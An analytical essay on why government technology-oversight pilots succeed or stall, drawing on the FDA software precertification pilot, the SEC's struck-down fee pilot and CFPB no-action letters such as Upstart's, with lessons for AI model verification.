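# Why government pilots of emerging technology oversight succeed or stall, and what this means for AI model verification

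## What a regulatory pilot is and how to tell whether it worked

A regulatory pilot is a time-limited trial, run or authorised by a government body, of a technology under special permission or of a new way of overseeing it. Regulators often have to decide how to treat a new technology before good evidence about it exists, and much of that evidence can come only from people using it. For example, nobody knows how often delivery drones hurt people on the ground until drones have made many deliveries. A regulator can't find out if it bans the flights, but permitting them all would expose the public to whatever harm they cause. A pilot can permit some of the flights, so that the regulator gathers evidence while fewer people are at risk.

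AI regulators have the same problem, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. One response is AI model verification, in which someone other than the developer assesses whether a model meets a stated safety standard. US states enacted verification programmes in 2026. Governments have already run pilots on drones, medical software, financial products and driverless cars. Some of these pilots answered the regulator's question, while others ran for years without settling anything.

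### What is on trial

Officials use the word "pilot" loosely. Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, a review for the British Cabinet Office, found trials called "pathfinders", "trailblazers" and "pioneers", and met one minister whose officials had offered a choice of labels. Jowell wanted to reserve "pilot" for the rigorous early evaluation of a policy that is still open to change. Many official pilots don't meet that definition because, according to a summary of the review by PIRU, a British policy research unit, either nobody evaluated them or the decision came before the evaluators reported.

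Regulatory pilots differ in what they test. Some test a technology. The regulator gives an operator a waiver or exemption from a rule that still applies to everyone else, then observes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hopes to draw lessons for its drone rules this way, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Regulatory sandboxes test firms' products. Selected firms try their products on real customers under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. A regulator can also test its own review procedure, as the US Food and Drug Administration did in its software precertification pilot, or test a rule by applying it to some firms and not to similar ones, as the US securities regulator has done with stock trading.

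A pilot can test a technology, a rule or a review procedure, and evidence about one does not carry over to another. A year of safe drone flights under waiver is evidence about those drones and those operators. A general rule would also cover operators who would never have qualified for a waiver or asked for one, and their accident rate can't be estimated from the volunteers' record. This is a selection effect, a difference in results caused by who joined the pilot rather than by the pilot itself. AI verification is a review procedure, so a pilot needs to test whether the assessor's verdicts track how safe the models really are. A programme could approve fifty models without producing any information about that.

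Jowell makes a second distinction, between impact pilots, which measure a policy's effects against what would have happened without it, and process pilots, which test whether the policy can be carried out in practice. Many pilots try to do both. A verification pilot might show that assessors can finish their work on time and at an acceptable cost without showing whether verification makes anyone safer.

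### Four ways a pilot can end

A pilot is supposed to produce usable regulatory knowledge, meaning evidence specific and reliable enough to change or settle a named decision by a regulator or legislature. The White House budget office's definition of evidence, which GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2023) reproduces, is broader and includes any facts that bear on whether a proposition is true. Almost every pilot produces evidence by that standard, but the evidence is usable only if a regulator or legislature has to make a decision that depends on the proposition.

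When a pilot is due to end, the government can adopt the new approach, reject it on the evidence, extend the pilot without deciding, or let the pilot end without usable evidence. A pilot has stalled if it ends without usable evidence, or if the government keeps extending or replacing it without deciding.

Governments sometimes adopt a piloted policy for reasons unrelated to its merits. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) covers 633 policy experiments that Chinese central ministries began between 1980 and 2020, of which 53.9% became national policy. Carbon emission trading, for example, started in five cities and two provinces in 2011 and went national in 2021. But more than 80% of the experiments took place in localities that were richer on average than the ones left out, and local governments spent almost 5% more on the relevant policy area during the experiment, then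 stopped once the policy went national. Policies were also significantly more likely to go national when a test site happened to receive a windfall from land sales during the trial. The windfall had no bearing on the policy's merits, so some of these adoptions rested on a misreading of the results. Adoption is good evidence that a pilot worked only if the results would have persuaded someone with no stake in them.

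A pilot that leads a government to reject a flawed policy on the evidence has succeeded. Jowell counts it as a success because it may avert a much larger political or financial embarrassment. *Designing Better Pilot Programs* (Nordstrom 2009), a brief by a fiscal analyst for the North Carolina legislature, gives the example of a service that would cost $1 million to try in four schools and $600 million to provide in all 2,400 schools in the state. If the service does not work, the trial lets the state find out for $1 million. Similarly, it is better to discover that a review procedure lets unsafe products through when it covers ten firms than when it covers a whole industry.

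A negative result counts, however, only if the pilot could have detected a positive one. Jowell warns that a trial that is too short can give a false impression of failure. Nordstrom's rule of thumb is that a study comparing schools needs 40 to 50 in total, including those outside the programme. By that rule, the four-school trial was too small to settle the question either way.

Clean rejections are also surprisingly hard to find. In China, Wang and Yang report, few failed experiments end in formal cancellation; they just stop spreading. Britain's Earnings Top-Up pilot, which tested a wage supplement for several years, ended because an election brought in a government that preferred other measures. (It did help with the design of later policies, so it was hardly a waste.)

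Governments can keep extending a pilot for years without reaching a decision. One Chinese reform of county finances ran for more than a decade, in more than ten waves and 1,246 counties, and ended in 2015 without becoming national policy. Jowell notes that governments sometimes deliberately use a pilot to put off a controversial choice until money becomes available or the problem goes away. An extension can be reasonable if the first phase shows that a procedure is workable and the second is set up to find out whether it does any good. It is a bad sign when nobody has written down what the extra time is for.

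Nordstrom thought that most of North Carolina's pilots ended with nothing usable. This is an experienced insider's judgement, not a count, but Nordstrom lists specific faults: unclear goals, no control group, self-selected sites, too few sites, and too little time.

A pilot can generate a lot of activity without producing the evidence a regulator needs. The FAA's drone test sites had supported about 15,000 research flights since 2015 when GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) recommended that the agency draw up a plan for analysing the data. The number of flights measures activity, as does the number of firms admitted to a sandbox or miles driven on public roads. To write a rule, a regulator needs to know how often some harm occurs in the conditions the rule will cover, and how often it would occur otherwise. More flights make that estimate more precise only if someone recorded the right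 events and there is something to compare them with.

People can disagree about whether a pilot worked because they want different things from it. ANZSOG, a school of government for Australia and New Zealand, describes a framework by Marsh and McConnell that separates success in the policy-making process, success of the programme and political success. A sandbox that attracts firms and offends nobody does well politically, even if the regulator is no closer to a decision.

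### GAO's five practices and what became of their first test

The best-known American checklist for pilot design comes from an audit about paperwork. A 2014 law, the DATA Act, ordered a pilot to reduce the reporting burden on organisations that receive federal grants and contracts, and GAO's *DATA Act* (2016) examined the plans. To judge them it set out five leading practices:

1. Set clear, measurable objectives, and turn broad aims into specific questions that research can answer.
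2. Write down the assessment method, including what data to collect, from whom and how often, and how to compare the pilot's results with other efforts.
3. Fix criteria for scaling up, which means asking how closely the pilot's participants and circumstances resemble those of full implementation.
4. Make a detailed data-analysis plan that names who will do the analysis, when and how, and how it will lead to a conclusion about wider adoption.
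5. Communicate with stakeholders in both directions at every stage, from design to assessment.

GAO derived these practices from its earlier audits of pilots (two of its examples are tax-agency pilots), its technical guidance on designing evaluations, and outside studies, including Brookings Institution work on scaling up development projects. Staff at the three agencies under audit then reviewed the list and found it reasonable. The practices therefore summarize what auditors and evaluators had learned, but GAO did not derive them by comparing the results of pilots that did and did not follow them.

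The DATA Act pilot offers something like that comparison, on a tiny scale, because it had two halves. The health department ran the half on grants, which tested six ways of simplifying forms and reporting. The White House budget office led the half on contracts, which tested a single web portal where construction contractors would file their weekly payroll records. In 2016 GAO found that the grants plan partly followed the practices and the contracts plan did not follow them. The budget office revised its plan. In a follow-up review, *Implementation Progresses but Challenges Remain*, GAO found that both halves partly met each of the five practices.

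They ended very differently. According to GAO's *DATA Act* (2019), five of the six grant tests showed some reduction in burden. Some of this evidence was weak, since the main finding for the single financial reporting system was that 64% of participants believed it saved time. But the findings were specific, and the budget office used them in guidance to all agencies, which among other things made one standard form optional.

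For the contracts half of the pilot, officials planned to collect a year of weekly payroll records from at least 180 contractors, potentially 9,360 submissions, but received none. One contractor showed interest, then withdrew because its payroll format did not fit the portal and taking part would have meant extra work. Officials took no specific steps to deal with the lack of data until about seven of the twelve months had passed. They later opened the portal to annual reports on hydrofluorocarbons, a class of refrigerant gases, and received 11. No number of these reports could have shown whether the portal saved time, because reporting on these gases was a new requirement and there was no older process to compare it with.

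GAO blames a lack of continuing contact with contractors, which would make this a failure to carry out the fifth practice. That is fair, but a simpler explanation is that participation was voluntary, contractors already had working payroll systems, and the portal offered them nothing. Officials told GAO they knew at launch that few might join. More conversation might have revealed what would have persuaded contractors to join, but someone would still have had to offer it. None of the five practices directly addresses why anyone would take part, whether the agency has the legal power to act on the result, or whether the people doing the measuring are competent and independent. These questions may be minor in a pilot on paperwork, but they are likely to be central when the participants are companies with a product to defend.

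GAO still uses the list, and recently applied it to a Defense Department contracting pilot. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs*, last updated in July 2025, covers much of the same material in eight planning steps, organised around four topics: how implementation went, early signs of results, feasibility, and whether to scale up. It goes further than GAO in two useful ways. It advises agencies to expect evaluation to take a larger share of the budget than in an established programme. It also says a pilot should end with a decision to scale up, adapt, test further or stop, gives grounds for each option, and calls for a written record of the evidence behind the choice.

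The Australian guide also encourages managers to adjust a pilot while it runs. This suits a new public service, where the aim is to make the service work. It is riskier for a regulator who wants to know whether a particular procedure detects unsafe products, because each change to the procedure splits the results into smaller samples. Jowell saw the same danger in Sure Start, a British early-childhood programme that was adjusted as it ran, with "predictable risks for consistency of measurement".

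### Who can explain why a pilot ended as it did

Most of what outsiders know about a pilot comes from the agency that ran it, from auditors, or from academics, and each source is useful for different purposes.

Agency reports are the best source on who took part in a pilot, what the agency did and what it cost. They are least reliable on whether the pilot worked, because the agency is judging its own work. In August 2017 the budget office told Congress that results from the contracts half of its pilot showed a reduced administrative burden, although the portal had not yet received any submissions. Jowell recommends that the ministers and officials closest to a policy keep their distance from decisions about how to test it and how to publish the findings, which seems sensible.

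That episode is public because auditors investigated it. Auditors can demand plans, trace figures to source documents and compare the result with what the law required, so they are very good at establishing that evidence is missing and which step someone skipped. They are weaker at explaining causes. GAO's account of why the one interested contractor pulled out comes from government contracting staff, and why the other contractors never replied is guesswork. Auditors working from a checklist also tend to explain failure by the items on it.

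Academic case studies reveal more about motives than official reports do, because people will tell a researcher things that the reports leave out, such as that the minister had already decided. Ettelt and Mays (2013), in *Policy experiments trade off between rigour and relevance*, studied three English health and social care pilots using 55 documents and 31 interviews with policy-makers, site managers and evaluators. But Ettelt and Mays chose the three pilots for being influential, so these cases cannot show what usually happens.

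Large statistical studies can separate luck from merit, but they give less detail about each experiment. Wang and Yang could use land windfalls to make that separation only because they had hundreds of experiments. They class the 46.1% of experiments that did not become national policy as failures, so a trial that correctly exposed a bad idea counts the same as one that petered out. Their data also come from China, where local officials win promotion by making experiments look good. An American company in a pilot has other reasons to look good, and we don't know how far the Chinese figures apply to it.

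## Legal authority: the FDA's software precertification pilot

GAO's checklist does not cover whether an agency has the legal power to run a pilot properly or to act on what it learns. From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested a new way to review medical software, and concluded that it could not adopt the approach without a new law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, designed a much more rigorous pilot of trading fees, but an appeals court struck it down in 2020, before any of the new fee limits took effect.

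### Appraising the company first

Some software, such as an app that checks for an irregular heartbeat, is a medical device in its own right. The FDA reviews these products under a legal framework that dates from 1976, when medical devices were mostly hardware. Software companies change their products far more often than hardware makers do, and they can fix faults soon after finding them. A regulator that examines every product separately has trouble keeping up.

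The FDA's idea, called precertification or Pre-Cert, was to examine the company first. A company that could show it built, tested and monitored its software well would then face less review of each product. The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), bases the idea on three premises: good development processes produce safe and effective software; much of the paperwork for any one product describes processes that the company uses for all its products; and a regulator that makes sure those processes stay sound can do better than one that rereads the same descriptions in every application. The idea depends mostly on the first premise, which is an empirical claim and could be false for some companies or kinds of product.

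*FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, on the FDA Law Blog, lists the model's four parts. The FDA would assess the company's "organizational excellence". It would then decide whether a particular product needed any review before sale, carry out a streamlined review if so, and monitor how the product performed in real use.

The FDA launched the pilot in July 2017 and picked nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. In 2019 it published a working model of the programme, a test plan and a document on the pilot's legal basis. It also invited other software companies to volunteer as test cases.

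### What the FDA tested

The 2019 plan had a retrospective part and a prospective part. In the retrospective tests, FDA staff reviewed past submissions again under the Pre-Cert process, using a summary of a company appraisal in place of some of the usual software documents.

In the prospective tests, a volunteer company would apply to market a new product through an existing route called De Novo, and the FDA would review the application as usual. Staff would also put together a "mock" package from the findings of the company's appraisal and the parts of the application that a streamlined review would keep. They could then compare the two reviews to see whether the mock package gave an equally good basis for judging safety and effectiveness. Only the ordinary review counted towards the decision to allow the product on the market, so the test put no patient at extra risk.

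This design is sensible because each product serves as its own comparison. But the test measures agreement with ordinary review, so if both reviews miss the same dangerous fault, the result looks like a success.

In July 2019, the FDA announced that the retrospective tests it had run that May supported streamlined review, as Mulero (2019) reported in *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot*. The final report contains a narrower lesson. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that the company was precertified, if they weren't expected to examine the basis for it, or with a detailed account of the appraisal. Medium-length summaries worked worst and raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. This is probably because a summary prompts questions without giving reviewers enough detail to check the appraisal.

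Results from the prospective tests were less clear. In a September 2020 update, *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA wrote that information from the appraisals gave reviewers useful context, but that they still needed the documents that tie a product's clinical evidence to its intended use. The FDA had also masked some of the software documentation, and it found "variability" in how much of it a reviewer needed to see to reach an outcome comparable to that of the ordinary review. Neither this update nor the main text of the final report gives the number of products tested or the share on which the two reviews agreed, so outsiders can't tell how serious the variability was.

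The update also shows that, three years after launch, the FDA had built and tested only four of the twelve parts of its appraisal framework. It had not yet decided what threshold a company would have to reach, so no company could have failed. To get more test cases, it planned to use products it had already authorised. Those can help show which documents reviewers rely on, but not whether the new procedure would let bad products through. Since they had all passed ordinary review, a procedure that approved everything would give the same results.

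### How the law damaged the evidence

The FDA had said it would work within its existing powers. In October 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the agency that it was "unclear" which powers those were, or whether it would need new ones to precertify companies outside a pilot, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. The FDA sent a detailed reply in June 2019, and its published answer on the law was that it would run the pilot through De Novo. The senators released the reply that October, and the Office of Senator Warren (2019) announced that they still doubted the safety of the scheme and the FDA's authority to test it. Their new letter challenged De Novo as a legal basis, as Health Data Management reported in *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program*.

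No court ever ruled on the senators' objection. The FDA's existing powers turned out to be a serious handicap anyway, in three ways.

One was the number of companies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more persons, and a company counts as a person. The FDA enrolled nine. With so few companies, it could not have learned whether a good appraisal predicts safe software, even if all else had gone well. If it had ranked the nine and compared the top half with the bottom half, one company with one bad product could have reversed the result. The Act did allow a larger pilot with approval, and the FDA presumably had time to get it during the five years the pilot lasted.

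Using the De Novo route did the pilot more harm. This route is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device that have no equivalent on the market. When the FDA authorises a device this way, it writes requirements called special controls for that type of device. The pilot presumably used De Novo because the FDA could write Pre-Cert conditions into those controls. But most products are not the first of their kind, and the pilot had only nine companies, so the FDA found that few devices were available to test.

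The special controls would also have applied to companies that had never joined the pilot. A later product can get to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to the first one, but it then has to meet the same controls. If the FDA had authorised one participant's heart-rhythm app on condition that its maker pass an appraisal and report its software defects every month, a rival outside the pilot with an equivalent app would have had to do the same. McCarty (2022), in *FDA's pre-cert pilot for SaMD falters over lack of statutory authority*, described the problem as an inability to keep the pilot's results separate from everyone else's applications.

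The FDA therefore had too few devices to learn from and no way to confine the consequences to them. Pre-Cert packages remained "mock" throughout the pilot. Because no product reached patients by the new route, nobody could observe how such a product performed, which would have been the pilot's most valuable evidence. The FDA could try the model's final stage, monitoring in real use, only on software that had been through ordinary review.

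The third handicap was that the FDA could not require participants to provide any information beyond what the law already required. They volunteered much more, but each company measured its work differently, and the FDA had trouble combining the results into a repeatable method. Because the extra disclosure was voluntary, companies could also withhold unfavorable figures.

### Faults that new powers would not have fixed

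In its final report, the FDA puts most of the emphasis on missing authority, but it also acknowledges mistakes that had little to do with the law. It did not set criteria for the early appraisals in advance because it did not want to constrain the design too soon. Staff spent three or four days at a company discussing how it worked. That was a reasonable way to begin, but the findings were too vague to support a regulatory decision. The FDA later asked companies for objective evidence before a visit, and when the pandemic restricted travel, it tested appraisals that relied on remote work. It concluded that any routine programme would have to define beforehand what it was appraising and use specially trained teams.

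The difficulty of combining the companies' data was also partly a design fault. Because the FDA had stopped at nine participants, it could have asked each one for the same short list of figures, defined in the same way, without the budget office's approval. Some might have refused, but the FDA would have learned something from the refusals too.

The FDA gathered 250 key performance indicators (KPIs) and metrics from site visits, appraisals, a public workshop, written comments and the literature. It sorted the common ones into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing (checking that an update has not broken something that used to work), releases, rollbacks, services, and security. The result was a list of what software companies measure. To use it for appraisal, the FDA needed to know which indicators were associated with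 safer products, and it could not learn this from nine volunteers whose products had all passed through ordinary review. It observed that companies relied on these indicators, which is weak evidence that the indicators track safety. The agency also noted in 2020 that measures of health benefit were harder to find than measures of how people used a product or how well it ran.

### What the FDA learned

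The FDA's report contains two findings that anyone designing an appraisal can use. The FDA found that indicators of how well a company's processes worked were more informative than the company's written procedures, and that remote appraisals were workable, though in-person visits went into considerably more depth. Jones (2022) was therefore a little harsh in complaining that the report had no "key findings" apart from the 250 indicators. The complaint appeared in *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a post to a system safety mailing list whose title names the wrong agency.

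Most importantly, and contrary to the original idea, the FDA concluded that appraising a company could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. The wording leaves open whether it could for some of them. Even among low-risk devices, the agency was not ready to identify any for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A well-run company can still build a product that doesn't work on patients, and the only way to find out is to examine the product. The same caution applies to AI verification that examines a developer's safety procedures but does little testing of the model.

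These findings are the FDA's judgements, and outsiders have no good way to check them. Participants provided some confidential commercial information that the agency could not disclose, and the observations it published are general and not specific to any company.

The pilot stalled on its main question because it did not settle whether an appraisal plus a streamlined review gives as much assurance as ordinary review. The FDA ended it in September 2022, concluding that the model was "not practical to implement" under current law. That conclusion leaves open whether the model would work. The agency asked for new authority to create a route that would supplement the existing ones. In July 2026 the FDA's page on the *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* still listed the pilot as completed and still stated that a new approach would require legislation.

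### The trading pilot that a court struck down

Unlike the FDA, the SEC had ample power to act on its pilot's results, but a court ruled that it lacked the authority to run the pilot.

Most American stock exchanges charge a fee to the party that accepts a standing offer to buy or sell, and use most of the money to pay a rebate to the party that posted the offer. Since 2005 the SEC has capped the fee, originally at $0.003 a share. Critics argued that rebates give brokers an incentive to send customers' orders wherever the rebate is highest, even if the customer would get a better deal elsewhere. Defenders replied that rebates encourage traders to post better prices. In 2016 an SEC advisory committee voted 15 to 1 for a trial, and the commission adopted the Transaction Fee Pilot in December 2018.

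The SEC's trial was far better designed as research than Pre-Cert. The SEC would randomly assign 1,460 stocks to two test groups of 730. In the first, the cap would fall to $0.001 a share, and in the second, exchanges could not pay rebates. The remaining stocks would stay under the old rules for comparison. The trial would last one or two years, with six months of data collection before and after. Every exchange had to take part, so volunteers could not skew the results.

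The New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq and Cboe sued. They had commercial reasons, described in a blog post from the law journal MBELR. Exchanges earn much of their money by selling market data and connections, that income depends on their share of trading, and rebates help them keep that share. They also had a reasonable complaint that the pilot was unfair because it did not cover the off-exchange venues that compete with them.

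In June 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the exchanges in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. SEC* (Edwards, 2020), holding that the SEC had acted without authority from Congress. The SEC had relied on its general power to make rules that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the securities laws. Judge Edwards wrote that this power does not cover every rule an agency finds useful. The same law forbids the SEC to burden competition unnecessarily, yet the commission had argued only that it needed the data and had never found that the fee limits themselves were necessary or appropriate.

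The SEC's neutrality also counted against it. The agency took no side in the argument over rebates, identified no fault in the existing rules and proposed no new rule to test. It had written that the pilot would succeed if it gave the market an "exogenous shock" big enough to measure. Economists would consider this an ordinary description of a good experiment, but Edwards saw an "aimless" regulation that would impose large and unequal costs just to find out whether there was a problem worth regulating. The court held that a regulation must address a problem the agency has identified, unless the statute says otherwise.

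Edwards also objected that the SEC could not predict the pilot's effect on the market. The SEC replied that a guess made without data would be worthless, since the trial was meant to collect that data. That seems right as a matter of research, but it is less comforting to a company that has to bear the costs.

Judge Pillard agreed with the result but thought the case was much closer. Pillard's concurring opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, said that the SEC certainly may run pilots to inform its rules, and that even the exchanges accepted this if a pilot met the standards for any other rule. The commission had studied the fees for almost ten years and described the critics' case in detail, but it had not stated what problem it suspected, how the trial would test for it, and what kinds of steps might follow. Without such a statement, a court can't distinguish an effort to protect investors from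 "academic curiosity". On this view, adding a few paragraphs to supply it might have saved the pilot. Pillard stressed that stating a testable hypothesis is not the same as prejudging the issue.

In 2024, without attempting another pilot, the SEC cut the cap to $0.001 for every stock priced at a dollar or more, the level it had wanted to test on 730 stocks. The exchanges sued again and lost. Judge Garcia (2025) held in *Cboe Global Markets, Inc., et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* that the SEC could rely on economic theory and the information it had, and that the law does not generally require an agency to produce empirical evidence.

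So the SEC could lawfully impose a lower fee cap on the whole market without a trial, after a court had stopped it from testing that cap on a sample. There is a legal logic to this, because by 2024 the commission had named the problems it wanted to fix and had new studies from outside researchers. It had also decided to shrink the minimum step between quoted prices, which made a lower fee cap unavoidable. But the SEC conceded that it still did not know how far brokers act on their conflict of interest, which the pilot was designed to help measure.

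### What a legislature has to grant

A pilot that imposes burdens on unwilling companies needs a statute that authorises it, or at least an agency that can name the problem the pilot addresses. It is safest for the legislature to use the word "pilot", because an instruction to "study" something may not be enough. Edwards treated an earlier SEC trial, on price steps, as ordered by Congress, but Pillard pointed out that the law had required only a study and that the SEC had run the trial under its general powers. Explicit wording has become more valuable since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute authorises. Broad grants of power still count, as the SEC's victory in 2025 shows, but an agency can't expect a court to defer to its interpretation of a vague grant.

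Permission to run the trial would not have rescued Pre-Cert, which relied on volunteers and still produced poor evidence. A regulator in the FDA's position would need several further powers:

- to require participants to report specified data in a common format, and to collect the same data from a comparison group
- to make decisions that bind only the participants and lapse when the pilot ends, so that a trial condition does not become a rule for the whole industry
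- to enrol as many companies as the question needs, with any paperwork approval settled at the start
- to adopt the new procedure if it meets a stated standard, or else a duty to bring the results to the legislature by a fixed date

The Paperwork Reduction Act binds only federal agencies, so a state that pilots AI verification will not face the ten-person threshold, though it could easily face the other obstacles. A voluntary programme avoids most of the legal risk that ended the SEC's pilot, but it leaves the regulator dependent on what companies choose to disclose.

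### Should a regulator start without full authority?

The FDA's approach can reasonably be defended. A legislature may want evidence before it rewrites medical device law, and an agency may not know which powers to ask for until it has tried to work without them. The pilot exposed patients to no additional risk. An agency also needs no new powers to study how to carry out an appraisal, including whether it can be done remotely.

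The main obstacles were visible from the beginning. The ten-person threshold is in the regulations, and anyone who knew how De Novo works could have predicted that special controls would also apply to other companies. The senators had raised the question of authority in 2018. Two years later the FDA was still writing that it "will consider obtaining legislative authority". When it finally asked Congress for that authority, it had not published how often the two kinds of review agreed and had no evidence that appraisals identify safer companies, so Congress had little reason to act.

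Starting early is easier to defend if the agency sticks to questions it can answer under its existing powers and sets a date for going to the legislature. The FDA, for example, held years of past applications, including ones it had turned down. It could have removed the software documents that an appraisal was meant to replace, given the files to reviewers who did not know the outcome, and counted how often they reached the original decision. This study would have needed no volunteers, De Novo applications or new law. It would have given Congress figures on how often reviewers go wrong without the documents, though it could not have shown that appraisals work.

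## Why firms join: federal and state sandboxes in the United States

The FDA's precertification pilot and the payroll portal that no contractor used both relied on volunteers. A firm joins a voluntary pilot if it expects to gain more than it gives up, so the pilot's terms affect who takes part and what the regulator can learn.

The most obvious gain is relief from a rule. If a firm sees a 5% chance of an enforcement action that would cost it $10 million, a promise of no action is worth about $500,000 to it. The firm won't apply if the paperwork, reporting and extra supervision would cost more. Legal certainty has value even for a firm that believes it is complying, because investors and business partners may avoid a product whose legal status is unclear. A firm may also want to reach the market sooner, or to tell customers that a regulator has looked at its product. It has to weigh these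 benefits against the risk that the data it discloses could help a rival or turn up in a lawsuit, and against the delay if the regulator must review each change to the product.

These motives skew the sample in two directions. Relief is most valuable to firms whose products are most likely to break the rule, while firms whose figures look good have the least to lose from disclosure. A regulator often can't tell which kind of firm has volunteered.

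### A stingy offer and a generous one

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, began offering no-action letters in 2016. These letters tell a firm that the agency does not intend to act against it over a particular product. The first version of the scheme had demanding application requirements, according to the CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019). A firm had to show a substantial benefit to consumers, compare its product's risks with those of rival products, and agree to share data on how the product affected consumers. It also had to disclose any threatened investigation or lawsuit over the product or a similar one, including those against its business partners.

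In return, the firm got a letter in which staff said they had no present intention of recommending action. Staff could revoke the letter at any time and for any reason. ABA Banking Journal, a bankers' trade publication, covered the policy under the headline *CFPB Finalizes Unavailing ‘No-Action’ Letter Policy* (2016). The Bureau issued one letter in nearly three years.

The Bureau later blamed the low interest on burdensome applications. That is plausible, but the Bureau had also designed the scheme to issue no more than three letters a year, so some of the shortfall was intentional.

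In 2019, under new leadership, the Bureau offered firms better terms. Each letter would commit the agency itself and, by default, have no expiry date. The Bureau aimed to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application. It no longer generally expected recipients to share consumer data, though they still had to report material changes and signs that a product was not performing as expected. A parallel scheme, the Compliance Assistance Sandbox, went further by offering immunity from liability under certain laws.

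This brought in more participants. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) counts 10 letters or similar orders from the office that ran the schemes. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Issues First No-Action Letter Under Newly Revised Policy* (2019) reports that the first letter under the new policy answered a request the federal housing department made on behalf of more than 1,600 housing counselling agencies. Bank of America and a bank trade group received letters on small loans for which lenders judge credit risk by the customer's cash flow. Payactiv, which gives workers early access to their wages, received an order stating that its product was not "credit" under the main federal law on loan disclosures.

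Several of these recipients were large, established organisations that wanted a legal question settled. That is a legitimate aim, but answering a legal question for a bank does not produce evidence about a technology. The Bureau had attracted more participants partly by giving up its claim to data it could have learned from. It could still negotiate for data case by case, and it did so with Upstart, the only recipient under the old policy.

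### What the Bureau could learn from Upstart

Upstart runs an online platform that assesses loan applicants for banks. Its machine-learning model uses information about applicants' education and employment as well as the usual credit data. This created a risk of illegal discrimination, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and a borrower's college can be correlated with race. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) said the general principles were clear but nobody knew how much testing would satisfy the law for a model like this one.

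The first letter, in September 2017, covered that Act for three years. Upstart agreed to a compliance plan and sent the CFPB information about its model every quarter. The CFPB expected to learn how such models affect access to credit, especially for groups that lenders had traditionally served badly. In November 2020 the CFPB issued a second letter, which also covered unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. Upstart agreed to more reporting and more testing for discrimination.

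About 22 months into the first letter, the CFPB published highlights of the results in a blog post, *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, and the average annual interest rate (APR) on approved loans was 16% lower. Applicants with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, were approved about twice as often. For 2019, Upstart later reported 44% more approvals and APRs 4.79 percentage points lower.

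These impressive figures don't support much of a conclusion. The traditional model was a hypothetical one that Upstart built from its own approximation of the variables simple lending models use, such as credit score, income and the number of recent credit inquiries. A real competitor might have done better. Upstart ran the simulations, and the Bureau did not replicate them. The applicants had chosen to apply through Upstart, perhaps because they expected other lenders to turn them down.

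The figures also combined the effects of machine learning and the unconventional data, so the published results cannot show whether education, the contentious input, helped at all. A third model, using machine learning on only ordinary credit data, would have separated the two effects.

More approvals are good for borrowers only if they can repay. Upstart reported that losses on bundles of its loans were about half of what Kroll, a credit rating agency, had predicted. This shows that Kroll was too pessimistic about Upstart's loans, but not how the same borrowers would have fared with a conventional lender.

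The discrimination test had a subtler weakness, because it measured whether Upstart's model produced greater disparities than the traditional one. Suppose a traditional model approves 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and a new model approves 25% more of each group, raising the rates to 50% and 25%. Both groups are better off, but Black applicants are still half as likely as white applicants to get a loan. Upstart's reported increases ranged from 23% to 29% across the groups it tested. It found no disparities that called for further analysis under its compliance plan, but that finding is compatible with a large gap in approvals.

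### What an outside monitor found

An outside monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, did find a gap when it examined Upstart's model. Upstart had agreed to the examination with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and an advocacy group that had accused the company of charging graduates of historically Black colleges more. They signed the agreement on 1 December 2020, one day after the Bureau issued its second letter.

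Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes the method. The monitor first looked for variables that closely stand in for race, sex, national origin or age, and found no good evidence of any. It then tested for disparate impact, a harmful effect on a protected group, whether intended or not. Under this doctrine, a lender can defend a model with such an effect by showing that the model serves a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

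Approval rates for Black applicants were lower by a margin that was "statistically and practically significant". The monitor stressed that such a gap is common in credit models and does not by itself prove a violation. It also identified an alternative model that would have reduced the gap and would probably have been viable.

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but not its standard for judging alternative models. Any measure of a model's accuracy has a margin of error. The monitor argued that an alternative should count as good enough if its accuracy is likely to fall within the existing model's margin of error. Upstart replied that this would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The monitor was not persuaded, but it conceded that a court might require an alternative to match the existing model's measured accuracy exactly. It warned that lenders would then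 rarely, if ever, have to adopt a fairer model.

This was much closer to knowledge regulators could use than anything the Bureau published. It identified a specific legal question that a regulator could settle, and the parties jointly asked regulators for guidance on that question. It came from an agreement that advocates had negotiated outside the pilot. Upstart deserves some credit for giving the monitor access to data and a working model, which lenders rarely share.

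### Why the arrangement ended

The second letter required Upstart to tell the CFPB about significant changes to its model before making them. On 13 April 2022 the company gave notice that it planned to add a large number of variables. The CFPB said it needed time to evaluate them. Upstart preferred not to wait and asked the CFPB to terminate the letter, which the agency did that June.

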